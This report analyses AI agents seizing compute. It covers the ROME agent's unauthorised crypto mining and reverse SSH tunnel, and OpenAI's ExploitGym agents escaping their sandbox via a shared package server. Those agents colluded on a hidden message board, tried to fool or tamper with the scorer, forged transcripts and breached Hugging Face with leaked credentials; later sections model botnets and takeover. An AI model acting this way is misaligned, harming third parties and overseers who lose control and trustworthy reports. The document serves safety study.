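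But the original case for the threshold, which Kinniment and colleagues made, was that replication makes other limits unreliable. A developer can estimate what a model might do in an afternoon on the developer's own machines, but it is much harder to estimate what thousands of copies might do over several years while they earn money, improve their software and perhaps train successors. That argument has not become weaker, and the companies downgraded the threshold in the same two years that success on these tests went from rare to common.

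A threshold at Anthropic or OpenAI would not have applied to the models that copied themselves in these experiments, because those were open models from other developers. Anyone who has downloaded an open model can keep running it, whatever its developer later decides.

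## ROME: a coding agent that mined cryptocurrency in training

In the replication experiments, researchers told the models to take over other computers. In December 2025, a team at the Chinese technology company Alibaba reported that an AI agent had used some of the team's chips to mine cryptocurrency while the team was building a coding model called ROME. The agent's instructions did not mention mining, and its tasks did not require it.

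ROME's cryptocurrency mining is probably the best-known real case of an AI system diverting computing power without being asked, but it is poorly documented. *Let It Flow* (2025), a long technical paper on building ROME, describes it in about two paragraphs. The incident became widely known only in March 2026, through news reports such as Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto*.

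### How ROME learned to use a computer

ROME is a language model with 30 billion parameters, of which it uses only about 3 billion at a time, according to The Block's *Alibaba-linked AI agent hijacked GPUs for unauthorized crypto mining, researchers say* (2026). That is fairly small for an agent. ROME fixed 57.4% of the software bugs in SWE-bench Verified, a standard test, but completed only 24.7% of the command-line jobs in another, Terminal-Bench 2.0.

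ROME first learned by imitation. Its developers took one of Alibaba's Qwen models and trained it further on code from about a million public software projects. They then trained it on more than a million trajectories, which are step-by-step records of an agent's commands and their results. Stronger models, including Claude, produced many of these trajectories.

Reinforcement learning came next. The agent worked on each task in an agent loop inside a sandbox, where it could write files and run programs. Software then ran tests the agent had not seen, and the agent earned a reward only if its work passed all of them. Training adjusted the model's weights to make the commands in successful attempts more likely, and the updated model made the next round of attempts.

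The developers chose about 2,000 tasks for this stage. Their system could run tens of thousands of sandboxes at once, far too many for anyone to watch. Each sandbox had its own limits on network access to contain agents that misbehaved.

### The firewall alerts

Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of security violations from the training servers. They included attempts to reach the company's internal network and traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining. The developers first suspected an outside intruder or a mistake in their network settings.

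But the violations kept coming back at irregular times over several training runs. The developers compared the firewall's timestamps with their own records and found that the suspicious traffic consistently coincided with particular episodes in which the agent was running code. They saw in the model's logs that the agent had issued the commands that led to the traffic.

They describe two behaviours in particular. In one, the agent opened a reverse SSH tunnel from an Alibaba Cloud machine to an outside address. SSH is a standard way of controlling a computer remotely. Firewalls usually block connections from outside but let many outgoing ones through. In a reverse tunnel, the inside machine makes the connection and keeps it open, so whoever controls the outside machine can send commands back through it.

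The agent also mined cryptocurrency on GPUs, chips that the developers had obtained for their own work. It already had access to these chips, and the developers do not report that it broke into any other computer to get more.

Neither behaviour takes much ability. Mining programs are free, and a single command can open a tunnel if the network allows it. The sandbox was supposed to restrict such connections, but the developers do not explain whether its limits were missing, wrongly set or evaded.

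They responded by training the model to avoid many kinds of unsafe behaviour. They built tasks with hidden unsafe shortcuts, such as changing a protected system file to finish a code-editing job, and trained the model on examples that complete the tasks safely.

### What the developers did not publish

The developers analysed their logs across the whole dataset but published only the three broad categories into which they sorted the problems. They give no commands or extracts from the logs. They do not name the currency or say how much the agent mined, on how many chips or for how long. They also do not say what the tasks were, who controlled the outside address or what the model wrote before it acted. The last omission matters most because language models often write out their reasoning before they issue a command.

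The agent may not have been ROME. The developers never name the model, and they describe the incident in a part of the paper about preparing training data, a process in which other models generated many of the trajectories. They mention "RL traces" and "iterative RL optimization", which suggests the agent was ROME or an earlier version of it. But it might have been one of the stronger models that ROME learned from.

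News reports have not filled these gaps. The team and Alibaba did not immediately respond to Axios's request for comment. The OECD's *Alibaba AI Agent ROME Engages in Unauthorized Crypto Mining and Network Tunneling* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, is an AI-generated summary of press coverage.

### Was the mining a means to an end?

The developers call the events "instrumental side effects" of tool use during reinforcement learning. The phrase is hard to interpret, because an instrumental action is a means to some goal and a side effect is not. Semafor's *Chinese AI agent attempts unauthorized crypto mining* (2026) took "instrumental" literally and connected the case with instrumental convergence, which would mean that the agent sought resources because they would help with its task. But the developers may not have chosen the word very carefully. One reader ran the paper through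 an AI-text detector, which marked the passage containing the phrase as machine-written and most of the rest as human. Such detectors make mistakes, and a machine-written account can still be accurate.

Mining would have been a poor way to get resources. The developers say that a round of attempts may last hundreds of seconds. If a chip earned a dollar a day by mining, ten minutes would bring in 0.7 cents. The agent would then have had to sell the coins and rent a machine before the attempt ended. It would have started any later attempt in a fresh sandbox, with no memory of where the coins were. Mining would also have used up computing power that the agent already had. Models sometimes follow foolish plans, so this doesn't rule out the instrumental reading, but nothing the developers published supports that reading.

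Live Science's *An experimental AI agent broke out of its testing environment* suggests that the agent mined cryptocurrency to get a high reward. That would be reward hacking, which the developers do not claim. *Agent Lightning v1.0* (2026) describes a case of reward hacking in which coding agents looked up the reference solution in a project's history or downloaded it from the web. Training reinforces copying the solution because it helps an agent pass the tests, whereas mining does not.

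Suppose an agent mines in 1% of its attempts and passes the tests 30% of the time whether it mines or not. Then 1% of the rewarded attempts include mining, and on average training leaves the mining rate unchanged. If mining slowed the work enough to cut the pass rate to 20% when the agent mines, only about 0.7% of the rewarded attempts would include mining, and training would slowly remove it.

Chance could still reinforce it for a while, because every step in a successful attempt shares in the reward. ROME's developers gave a step that came n steps before the end a credit of

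γ^n × R,

where R is the reward and γ is a number no greater than 1. If γ were 0.9, a mining command ten steps before the end of a successful attempt would get 35% of the credit that the last step got, even though it contributed nothing. On a hard task with few successes, a couple of accidents like this might turn mining into a habit. This is probably the best sense one can give to "side effects" of reinforcement learning. It would tend to make the mining more frequent as training went on, though, and the developers saw no clear pattern over time.

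### Imitation, hidden software or a staged crime

The agent may simply have copied something from its training data. Public code includes mining software, and system administrators commonly use tunnels. Live Science also suggests that the training data may have covered mining, though nobody outside the team can check. A model trained on such material will occasionally produce these commands in the wrong place, and training involves so many attempts that even very rare mistakes occur. If one attempt in 100,000 went wrong like this, a million attempts would include about ten such mistakes. That would fit the irregular timing of the alerts, and reinforcement learning need not have rewarded any of the mistakes.

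Another possibility is that the agent ran somebody else's malicious code. In a reply to sfv, in *sfv s shortform*, a thread on LessWrong, one commenter suggested that the agent had installed a malicious software package. The commenter pointed out that a tunnel out of Alibaba Cloud is almost useless to an agent already working inside it, but very useful to an outside attacker looking for machines to mine on. This is a good point about the tunnel, which the instrumental reading explains badly. (Another reply in the thread suggested that the agent saw the sandbox as an obstacle and wanted to bring in more resources for its task.)

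Attackers hide mining software in material that AI developers use. *Your Space is My Zone* (2026) identifies 43 AI apps, hosted on two public sites, that contained mining code, some of it disguised as an ordinary program. *China sounds alarm over AI ‘skills’ that evade guard rails* (Chang, 2026) reports a warning from China's cybersecurity agency that malicious add-ons for AI systems can trick users into running mining software.

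The developers' main evidence does not settle this. They matched the suspicious traffic to the agent's activity, which makes an intruder working independently of the agent unlikely. But a malicious package could produce the same match, because the command to install it would appear in the logs just before the traffic. In another LessWrong discussion, one person could not imagine competent researchers reading the logs and missing this, and another replied that they could easily imagine it. The developers could resolve the matter by publishing the commands, or just by saying whether the episodes had a package in common.

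In March 2026 someone posting as FutureLab2025 gave a more specific explanation. The account appears to belong to Alibaba's Future Living Lab, which helped create ROME's training software, according to ROLL Team's *Elite RL Research Team*. The post says that a model had to investigate abnormal processor use on a server during a security audit, and that it went beyond its instructions by simulating a cryptocurrency miner to "construct a suspicious process scenario".

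This explanation is quite plausible. Hidden mining is a common cause of unexplained processor use, so a model trained on many security reports would predict a miner. If it found none, it might produce one, much as the agents of 2023 sometimes made up results when they got stuck. The explanation also fits the irregular alerts, because training repeats tasks, and the model could have made the same mistake each time this task came up.

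But the post conflicts with the paper. The post says that everything happened in a strictly isolated sandbox, that it affected nothing external, and that monitoring caught it immediately. In the paper, the agent acts outside the intended sandbox, connects to an outside address and diverts computing power from training, and the developers at first mistake this for an intrusion. The post also does not mention the tunnel. It may describe only one of several episodes, or the team may have been playing down an embarrassing story.

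From the available evidence, imitation or a misunderstood task seems more likely than a search for resources. More than one explanation could also be true. For example, the agent might have copied a command from its training data that fetched a malicious package.

### The five requirements

The incident does not show a *gain*. More computing power might have helped with some of the tasks, but mining produces only money, and the developers do not report that the agent spent or moved any.

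ROME clearly had the *options*, since a coding agent can write the command that starts a miner. A theorem prover running on the same chips could have wasted their computing time only by searching for longer.

The agent also had a *channel*, which was wider than the developers intended. The training software ran each command without human approval, which was necessary for the agent to make huge numbers of attempts. If the paper is right about the tunnel, the sandbox's network limits failed as well. The alarm came from the firewall, a separate system that the agent did not control.

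*Persistence* is harder to judge. The behaviour recurred over several runs, but each run may have gone wrong separately in the same way. The developers do not report that the agent kept mining after someone tried to stop it, or that it tried another route when the firewall blocked one. A tunnel can give an attacker a way back in only if someone is using the machine at the other end.

There was almost no *conversion*. The developers mention higher costs and legal and reputational risk, but no harm to anyone outside the company.

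## The Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026

In July 2026, seven months after the report on ROME, agents running on two OpenAI models escaped OpenAI's test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, although nobody had told them to attack it. This incident was much larger than the ROME incident and is far better documented.

OpenAI published a technical report on 26 August. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) published an outside account the same day, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, based on about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and written reasoning. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, and Ryan Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety research group.

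The general-purpose models were doing a narrow task, a test called ExploitGym. The test gives an agent a program with a known flaw, which the agent must use to retrieve a hidden piece of data called a flag. OpenAI wanted to measure the models' full hacking ability, so it switched off the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The agents worked in separate sandboxes with no direct internet access, but they could all install software from the same internal package server. They used that server first to exchange messages and then to escape the sandboxes.

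### Warnings from May to July

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 May | An agent in training cannot reach files that its task requires. It tries to get online through the package server, fails, and leaves a file there. |
| 12–13 May | Another agent leaves a note on the server asking for a missing file. Others find notes like this and add their own. |
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet through the server. Around this time, an OpenAI team notices an agent using the notes and cases of forbidden internet access. |
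| 26–27 June | Agents taking ExploitGym gain administrator rights on the server. A monitoring tool raises an alarm, but on-call staff advise that the run need not stop. |
| 4–5 July | The agents' activity crashes the server. OpenAI discovers that they had taken control of it, and replaces it. |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes the tests. |
| 8 July | Agents get online again and start a new message board. |
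| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that an AI agent system has broken in. |
| 19–20 July | An alarm about OpenAI's own systems leads it to stop the tests. It then links its agents to the intrusion and tells Hugging Face. |

OpenAI's staff saw part of the problem on 26 May, 27 June and 5 July. The responders on 27 June worked out that agents were using the server as a message board. But according to OpenAI, when the tests resumed, the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the board or how much the agents' communication mattered. On 17 July, after reading Hugging Face's announcement, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether its own data was safe.

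OpenAI has since expanded its automated monitoring of models' written reasoning. It says the new system would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in. This is plausible because the agents wrote quite openly about their plans. But an alert helps only if somebody stops the run, and staff had decided against that in June.

### The scale of the attack

About 1,200 agents used the new message board between 8 and 13 July, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, a small minority of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched for the test.

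The agents got in by using login credentials that Hugging Face users had accidentally exposed online and by exploiting flaws in the company's software. They ran their own code on 41 of its data-processing machines. In under 13 hours, they went from one of these machines to administrator-level access across several clusters, which are groups of machines managed together. In its own analysis, Hugging Face counted about 17,600 automated actions in two and a half days, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

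The intruders took credentials, some private data and four private collections of source code. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no sign that they had tampered with the company's public models or datasets. The attack was serious, but the known damage was modest given how much access the intruders had.

### Impossible tasks and persistent agents

The agents' trouble began with tasks they could not do. According to OpenAI, 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks (22%) have never been solved by any model. Yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one.

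Wijk and colleagues cite a higher estimate from ExploitGym's creators, who put the share of programs that are impossible to exploit through the intended flaw at 30–40%. Both figures could be right if models got some of the flags in other ways.

OpenAI also found that agents were more likely to use the board when it let them reason for longer. The impossible tasks would partly explain this. Suppose 22% of tasks are impossible, and an agent has a 50% chance of solving a possible one in each hour of work. After five hours, only about 2% of the original agents would still be working on possible tasks, while 22% would still be working on impossible ones. About nine in ten of the remaining agents would then have no legitimate way to succeed. A generous time limit helps a few agents finish hard tasks, but it also gives many more stuck agents time to look for other routes.

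These agents kept finding new things to try, where most software would have stopped or repeated the same failed attempt. About 95% of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The other 5% came from GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also sells to the public.

### Reward hacking

Reward hacking means getting a high score by a route the designers did not intend. OpenAI found that the research model had learned to do this in training. In one task, an agent had to change a post's "last updated" time on a practice social media site, but the site had no way to set it. The agent looked around its environment, found a way to gain full control of the machine, changed the time directly and received a reward. Another agent had to recreate software that it could test but not see. It broke into the place where the original was stored, copied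 it and also received a reward.

In reinforcement learning, models are especially likely to learn to cheat from impossible tasks. Suppose an agent attempts an impossible task 100 times, trying an honest approach in 99 attempts and breaking into something in the other. The honest attempts all fail, so if the break-in works, only it earns a reward, and breaking in is all the model can learn from the task. OpenAI's review found that this sort of probing increased during one of the training runs that produced the research model.

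This is much better evidence about causes than there is for ROME, where nobody has shown that mining earned the agent anything. But it comes from OpenAI's own review, and the outside investigators did not examine the training.

### Stealing answers or fooling the scorer

OpenAI says the agents were trying to cheat by finding solutions online, but Wijk and colleagues say the agents already had the answers.

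Within four hours of the new board's first message, agents had worked out how ExploitGym generates its flags, according to a short summary by Greenblatt (2026) with the same title as the full report. They could then produce the correct flag for any task without attacking anything. But they had read the research paper on ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would also check their transcripts and fail any agent that had not used the intended flaw. OpenAI had not set up such a check, so the agents could have submitted their flags and received full marks.

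Instead they spent days trying to make their cheating look legitimate. Some tried to swap the programs they were supposed to attack for easier versions. Others tried to interfere with the scorer or falsify the records of what they had done. They targeted Hugging Face to find information about how the scorer worked.

The investigators had an AI system classify the reasons that 100 agents gave as they joined the attack. By its count, 97 wanted access to the scorer or information about it, 89 wanted solutions or records of earlier attempts, and 66 wanted shared infrastructure or credentials more generally. Most agents had several reasons, so interest in the scorer and interest in solutions or records often went together. The system classified the scorer as the main motive for around 60% of the agents and solutions or records as the main motive for roughly 30%. Wijk and colleagues did not have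 time to check these classifications carefully.

Their account is probably closer to the truth, because it explains why agents with a correct answer kept going. OpenAI's report also mentions attempts to deceive the scorer, but gives them much less prominence. If agents are only looking for answers, a company can try to prevent intrusions by hiding the answers better. But if they also try to deceive whatever checks them, a stricter check may lead to more elaborate deception unless the agents have no way to tamper with it. In this case, the agents' deception became more elaborate in response to a check that did not exist.

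### How the agents worked together

After hours of work, one agent concluded that the flaw it had been given could not reveal the flag. It had noticed other agents using the same package server, so it posted a request for help there, which started the main message board. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages.

The next morning, a second agent with the same task and a much larger reasoning budget took over the first one's notes. It divided the work into projects and sent hundreds of assignments. At its peak, it sent about a fifth of all assignments on the board. The agents also developed ways to share files, reserve equipment and object to one another's plans. Of the agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% soon joined it.

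Some agents did work that could only help the others. To learn how the scorer worked, agents set up scripts that would send a message to the board after they had submitted their answers and stopped running. Others ran experiments that could ruin their own tasks. One agent with plenty of budget left hesitated, then wrote, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational."

Reward hacking alone does not explain this well, since an agent gains no points when another agent succeeds. OpenAI thinks the behaviour carried over from training in which it had rewarded agents for cooperating through an official tool. It found that agents in one training run had also improvised forbidden channels. They did so at a fairly steady rate overall, but serious cases, such as sharing prohibited data, rose sharply.

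The cooperation was often clumsy. Agents overwrote one another's work, and one allowed only about 40 seconds for objections to a risky proposal. They confidently predicted system restarts that did not happen. By 13 July they had not found a general way to fool the scorer and had learned little about it from the break-in.

But working together made the agents harder to stop. When OpenAI replaced the package server in early July, it erased all the messages on the old board. Two days later, agents started a new board. They ran on a model that OpenAI had trained while the old board was in use, so erasing the messages could not remove what the model had already learned. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found material that earlier agents had left on the server and used it to regain administrator rights.

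Individual agents were less persistent. When Hugging Face cut off their access, some waited for it to come back, and one told the others that the route no longer worked. Most of the agents in the attack had already stopped by then, and the investigators could not establish why.

### Limits of the outside investigation

The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They accepted no payment, but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI set the dates they could cover, from 26 June to 13 July, and could remove confidential information from their report. The agreement excluded the model's training, OpenAI's safeguards and its response to the incident. Wijk and colleagues say that, except where they note it, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. They also say that their wish not to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in affected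 some of their decisions about the text.

They could not run the research model because OpenAI had blocked access to it. According to The Decoder, METR had argued a month earlier that a proper investigation would require running the models involved and examining their training data.

Many transcripts were millions of words or word fragments long, so the investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, to read them. It made mistakes and described agents' behaviour too charitably, and the investigators could not rule out that it had misled them. Agents had also falsified parts of at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, by making it look as though they had run one command when they had run another. The forgeries the investigators found were small, obvious tests, but better ones would have been harder to find.

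These limits cast more doubt on the finer details than on the main findings. OpenAI had little reason to invent evidence that its agents were attacking the scorer, and the investigators traced nearly all of a random sample of 100 messages to the agents that wrote them. The limits matter most for questions about OpenAI itself. Experts quoted by Common Dreams say that, as far as they know, everyone who examined the incident did so with OpenAI's consent. In September, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) asked OpenAI whether it had restricted the investigators' access to any information.

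### Did the agents do what they were asked?

Stokel-Walker (2026) quoted Alan Woodward, a visiting professor of cybersecurity at the University of Surrey, in *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack*. The article appeared the day after OpenAI disclosed the incident and a month before the full reports. Woodward denied that the agent had gone rogue. "It was asked to do something, and it did it," he said, adding that it had done so by cheating.

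He was right that the agents had no grudge against Hugging Face and no plan unrelated to their test, but they did not do what they were asked. Their instructions told them to use one particular flaw and warned that other approaches would fail. Many of the agents recognised this. One wrote that the user had authorised an attack only on the target server, and another gave "task impossible, peers doing it" as its reason for continuing. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, said in the same article that "rogue" was a fair word for behaviour so far outside what OpenAI intended, provided it did not imply that the model had developed malicious goals of its own.

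A few agents held back. One refused to take part in what it called malicious activity. Another vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset because that would have been social engineering, though the agents were already using stolen credentials. The investigators found between three and six agents that considered alerting a person, but none that tried.

Cotra, speaking for herself, not METR, calls the incident a major warning and perhaps the last clear one. Six months earlier, the typical published case was a single agent that altered a test so that it would pass, whereas in this incident more than a thousand agents worked together for days on deception. She feels that, compared with those earlier cases, this one is "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She expects the leading agents will probably be able to keep copies running secretly inside an AI company by early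 2027. Those agents might then weaken the company's monitoring, recruit newer models and gradually gain control of its work.

The percentage is a personal impression, since nobody has a way to measure the distance to a takeover. The later steps also require agents to hide from people for months, and these agents made little effort to do so. Cotra answers that they easily could have hidden if they had been trying to fool human investigators instead of a scorer. The falsified transcripts offer some support for this, since the agents created them to deceive a program but people later had to read them.

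A less dramatic interpretation is that OpenAI ran a dangerous test in a poorly sealed environment. Joshua Saxe, a security specialist quoted by Stokel-Walker, thought the company should have completely isolated that environment from the outside world. Doing so would probably have protected Hugging Face, and it is easier than changing what models learn. But it would not work for agents that need internet access to do their jobs, including most of the agents that companies sell.

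### Normal safeguards and other incidents

OpenAI says that its customers do not use models in this way. After the incident, it built a test to measure how often a model working on ExploitGym tries to compromise systems outside its task. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold with the instructions and surrounding software from OpenAI's products. A second model that reviews risky actions before they happen would also have flagged most of the dangerous ones in the transcripts OpenAI tried.

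This is encouraging because it suggests that fairly simple measures can greatly change an agent's behaviour. But the experiments were preliminary, and OpenAI reports how far the rate can fall, so the usual drop may be smaller. Frequent use could also cancel out much of the benefit. If a hundredfold drop took the rate from one run in 100 to one in 10,000, a million runs on similar tasks would still include about 100 attempts. The improvement also disappears whenever a developer runs the same model without those instructions, as OpenAI did here.

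Less serious cases were already fairly common. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* (2026) lists 44 cases, collected before the intrusion, in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. METR grades them for deception and for overreach, which includes acquiring or using resources not meant for the agent. Twenty-five involved both. No agent in the 44 cases effectively disabled monitoring or erased evidence from its logs.

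We cannot tell from the count how often agents misbehave, because nobody knows how many runs it came from. METR chose 18 cases from its own tests because they seemed interesting, found 24 in public documents and received two anonymously from companies. Of the public cases, 21 came from Anthropic's reports on its own models, perhaps only because Anthropic publishes more about such cases than its competitors do.

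Agents from other companies have also broken into real systems during tests, but some stopped. The AI Incident Database describes an Anthropic test in which a Claude model could not reach its fictional target, scanned about 9,000 addresses on the internet and broke into a real company's application. It reportedly stopped when it recognised that the company was real. Willison (2026) reports that Google said the same of its model. OpenAI's agents continued after recognising that Hugging Face was real, but the models that stopped suggest that a strong drive to finish a task does not always override a model's other training.

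### Access, credentials and computing power

The intrusion is a much clearer example of instrumental convergence than ROME's mining. Nobody had trained the agents to seek Hugging Face's passwords for their own sake. The agents wrote that access and credentials might help them find out about the scorer, which might help them pass. Some also collected access with no definite plan, on the grounds that more capabilities would be useful to the group.

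Computing power played only a small part. The agents used other people's machines to read private data, store files and reach the internet, none of which takes much processing. The models kept running on OpenAI's chips, and neither report describes an agent copying a model's weights elsewhere, as agents in the replication tests did when instructed to. OpenAI could therefore stop the agents by ending their runs.

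The agents did have one reason to value computing power, because each had a limited budget for reasoning. Agents with large budgets took on long projects, while those with little left were the first choice for risky experiments. Yet neither report describes an attempt to get a larger budget. That makes sense for agents that believed their tasks were impossible. More reasoning would not have made the intended flaw work, and information about the scorer seemed more useful.

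A very hard but solvable problem, such as the one in Minsky's story, would give an agent more reason to seek processors. These agents could have obtained some, because by 12 July they had enough control to start their own programs on two of Hugging Face's clusters.

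## How much computing power would be enough

The agents in the Hugging Face intrusion could start programs on other people's clusters. If they had used that access to get chips, the danger would have depended on how many they got and what they ran on them. Ten thousand chips would let a theorem prover search for slightly longer proofs, but could also run many thousands of copies of a language model.

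### The world's supply of AI chips

The research group Epoch AI measures the supply of computing power in H100-equivalents. The Nvidia H100 was the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024. In Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a chip that can do 2.3 times as many operations a second as an H100 counts as 2.3 H100s. This measure compares the chips' specifications, and their real performance can differ.

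According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, and around 16 million were running. OpenAI used about 1.7 million of these. The five AI developers with the most chips together probably had less than half the world's total.

In *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, Juniewicz and You (2026) estimate that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows about 2.5-fold a year. If the world's total AI computing power grows at a similar rate, it will reach about 50 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026. The largest site is Colossus 2 in Tennessee, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. The site's owner planned to expand it this year to about 1.4 million H100-equivalents, or roughly 3% of that total.

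Training a leading model takes a small part of this. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 operations to train. An H100 can do about 10^15 operations a second with 16-bit numbers, and a realistic average over a long job is 30% of that. At that rate, 10,000 H100s would take about 386 days to do 10^26 operations. That is too slow for a company racing its competitors, but 10,000 chips are only about one in 1,600 of those running at the end of 2025.

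Some plans for slowing AI down rely on governments monitoring the largest clusters. The day after Kaplan's disclosure, a LessWrong user worried in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) that smaller, unmonitored clusters might already be enough to train dangerous models. A reply pointed out that Kaplan's statement covers most, not all, of the year's Claude models, so the strongest ones may have taken more computing power. The owner of a small cluster would also need Anthropic's training methods, which are secret. But an agent doesn't need to train a model to run copies of one, because it can download an open model.

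### How many copies a chip can run

For each token it reads or writes, a language model does about two operations, a multiplication and an addition, for every active parameter. (Active parameters are the weights the model uses for that token, often a small part of the total.) A model with 50 billion active parameters therefore needs about 10^11 operations per token. A chip that does 10^15 operations a second at 30% use can handle

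(0.3 × 10^15) / 10^11 = 3,000 tokens a second.

If each copy of the model writes 30 tokens a second, about nine times as fast as a person speaks, one chip could run 100 copies.

This estimate is too optimistic because it leaves out reading. An agent reads its instructions, files and the results of its commands, and each token it reads takes about as much arithmetic as one it writes. If it reads 8,000 tokens for every 1,000 it writes, the chip processes nine tokens for each one written, and the number of copies falls from 100 to about 11.

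Memory lowers the figure further. For each token it produces, a chip has to move the active weights from its memory to its processing units. At one byte each, 50 billion weights take up 50 GB, and an H100 needs about 15 thousandths of a second to read them. A chip running a single copy could therefore produce no more than about 67 tokens a second, however fast it does arithmetic. Operators raise the total by running many copies together, so that the chip reads the weights once for all of them. But each copy needs its own working memory for the text it has seen. As that text gets longer, fewer copies fit and the chip has to move more data.

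Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates how much this matters for Kimi K2.6, an open Chinese model with a trillion weights, running on racks of 72 newer Nvidia chips. After adjusting for real tests, Epoch AI estimates an output of about 400,000 tokens a second per rack, or 5,600 per chip. The simple formula would have given 47,000 per chip, based on Kimi's roughly 32 billion active parameters and the chips' 10^16 low-precision operations a second. Estimated output falls by another factor of 40 when a request contains 128,000 tokens of input instead of 8,000.

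The table applies these reductions to the model with 50 billion active parameters.

| Chips | Copies, counting only writing | Copies reading 8,000 tokens per 1,000 written | Copies reading 128,000 tokens per 1,000 written |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 110 | 3 |
| 10,000 | 1 million | 110,000 | 2,800 |
| 1 million | 100 million | 11 million | 280,000 |

The last column may be too pessimistic, because Epoch AI assumes that the model reprocesses all of its input for each request. An agent can often reuse stored results from input it has already processed. But the strongest models may be much larger than the one in the table. A commenter on *My picture of the present in AI* guesses that some have about 800 billion active parameters, which would divide every figure by 16.

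These figures will also go out of date quickly. According to *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Li, 2026), the world's capacity to run agents grew much faster than its raw computing power, which rose 2.6-fold in the same period. Smaller models keep catching up with larger ones, so the same chips can run more copies of a model at a given level of ability.

### A botnet of home computers

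An agent that cannot rent chips might take over home computers instead. Some botnets have contained more than half a million machines, and Conficker infected millions. A million home computers averaging 10^13 operations a second could in theory perform 10^19 operations a second in total, the same as 10,000 H100s.

The botnet would be far worse at running a large model, though. At half a byte per weight, Kimi K2.6 takes up 500 GB. Codesota's *Silicon, priced honestly* (2026) lists the RTX 5090, a top graphics card for home use, with only 32 GB of memory. Most home computers have much less. If each machine can spare 5 GB for the weights, holding one copy takes 100 machines.

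Every token would have to pass through all 100 machines in turn. If each hop over the internet takes 30 thousandths of a second, a token takes 3 seconds, and an agent that writes 500 tokens before each action would act once every 25 minutes. Working on several requests at once would raise the group's total output, but no single request would finish sooner. Home computers also get switched off. If each machine had a 1% chance of dropping out in a given hour, a group of 100 would have a 63% chance of losing at least one that hour.

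A data centre avoids these delays because its chips are next to each other and have very fast connections between them. One of Epoch AI's racks can read all 500 GB of Kimi's weights from memory in less than a thousandth of a second. A home connection that uploads 20 megabits a second would take more than two days to send the same data.

Training would be harder still. In the usual method, machines work on different examples and then combine their corrections to every weight. For a model with 50 billion weights, one set of corrections at two bytes each is 100 GB, which would take 11 hours to upload. In a run with 100,000 such exchanges, uploads alone would take about 127 years. Google DeepMind's DiLoCo method, published in 2023, lets machines exchange corrections about 500 times less often, which would cut the upload time to three months. But training needs several times as much memory per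 weight as running the model, so each copy would again have to be spread over many homes.

A botnet is much better at running small models. A model with 30 billion weights takes up about 15 GB at half a byte each, so it fits on a good graphics card and can run on a single computer. If 5% of the million computers had such a card, the botnet could run 50,000 separate copies. One of the models that copied themselves in Palisade's experiment was about this size.

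It would also suit a simple theorem prover. Each machine could search a different set of candidate proofs and report back only if it found one, so slow connections would hardly matter. The narrow program could therefore make much better use of a million stolen home computers than a leading language model could, but it would use them only to look for proofs.

### Deeper search or more workers

Extra compute also buys a narrow program surprisingly little. If a prover has ten possible inferences at each step, there are 10^n sequences of n steps. Ten times as much compute lets it search exhaustively for proofs that are one step longer, and a million times as much adds six steps. In general, the length it can search is

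n = log c / log b,

where c is the number of sequences it can test and b is the number of choices at each step.

Chess engines avoid much of this by ignoring moves that cannot affect the result. With 30 legal moves in each position and the best possible pruning, an engine has to examine roughly 30^(n/2) positions to look n moves ahead, counting each player's moves separately. A thousand times as much compute then lets it see about four moves further, two for each side. Modern provers and engines also use neural networks to try promising steps first, which effectively reduces b. They still get better only at proofs or chess, and more compute doesn't help a prover once it has proved the theorem.

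A general model can use extra compute to think longer about one problem, and the returns diminish there too. But its operators can also start more copies and give them different jobs. With 110 copies, some could write software while others looked for security holes, answered customers' questions or studied biology. With 110,000 copies, they could do a thousand times as much of each job.

A thousand times as many copies wouldn't necessarily finish a single project a thousand times as fast. By Amdahl's law, if a tenth of the work has to happen in sequence, adding copies can make the project at most ten times as fast. Copies of one model also share its blind spots. Some jobs, such as defrauding people and looking for weak passwords, divide much more easily because one copy's progress hardly depends on another's.

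### Karnofsky's argument from numbers

In 2022, ten years after he defended tool AI, Holden Karnofsky argued that AI systems no cleverer than people could defeat humanity by outnumbering it. His essay *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, on his blog Cold Takes, assumes that the systems can do anything a person can do by working remotely, and that they coordinate against humans. He set aside why they would want to defeat humanity and considered only whether they would win.

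The argument starts from the fact that training a model takes far more compute than running it. Using a report by Ajeya Cotra, Karnofsky supposes that the first human-level system takes 10^30 operations to train and 10^14 operations a second to run. Whoever trained it could use the same chips to run it for

10^30 / 10^14 = 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million years.

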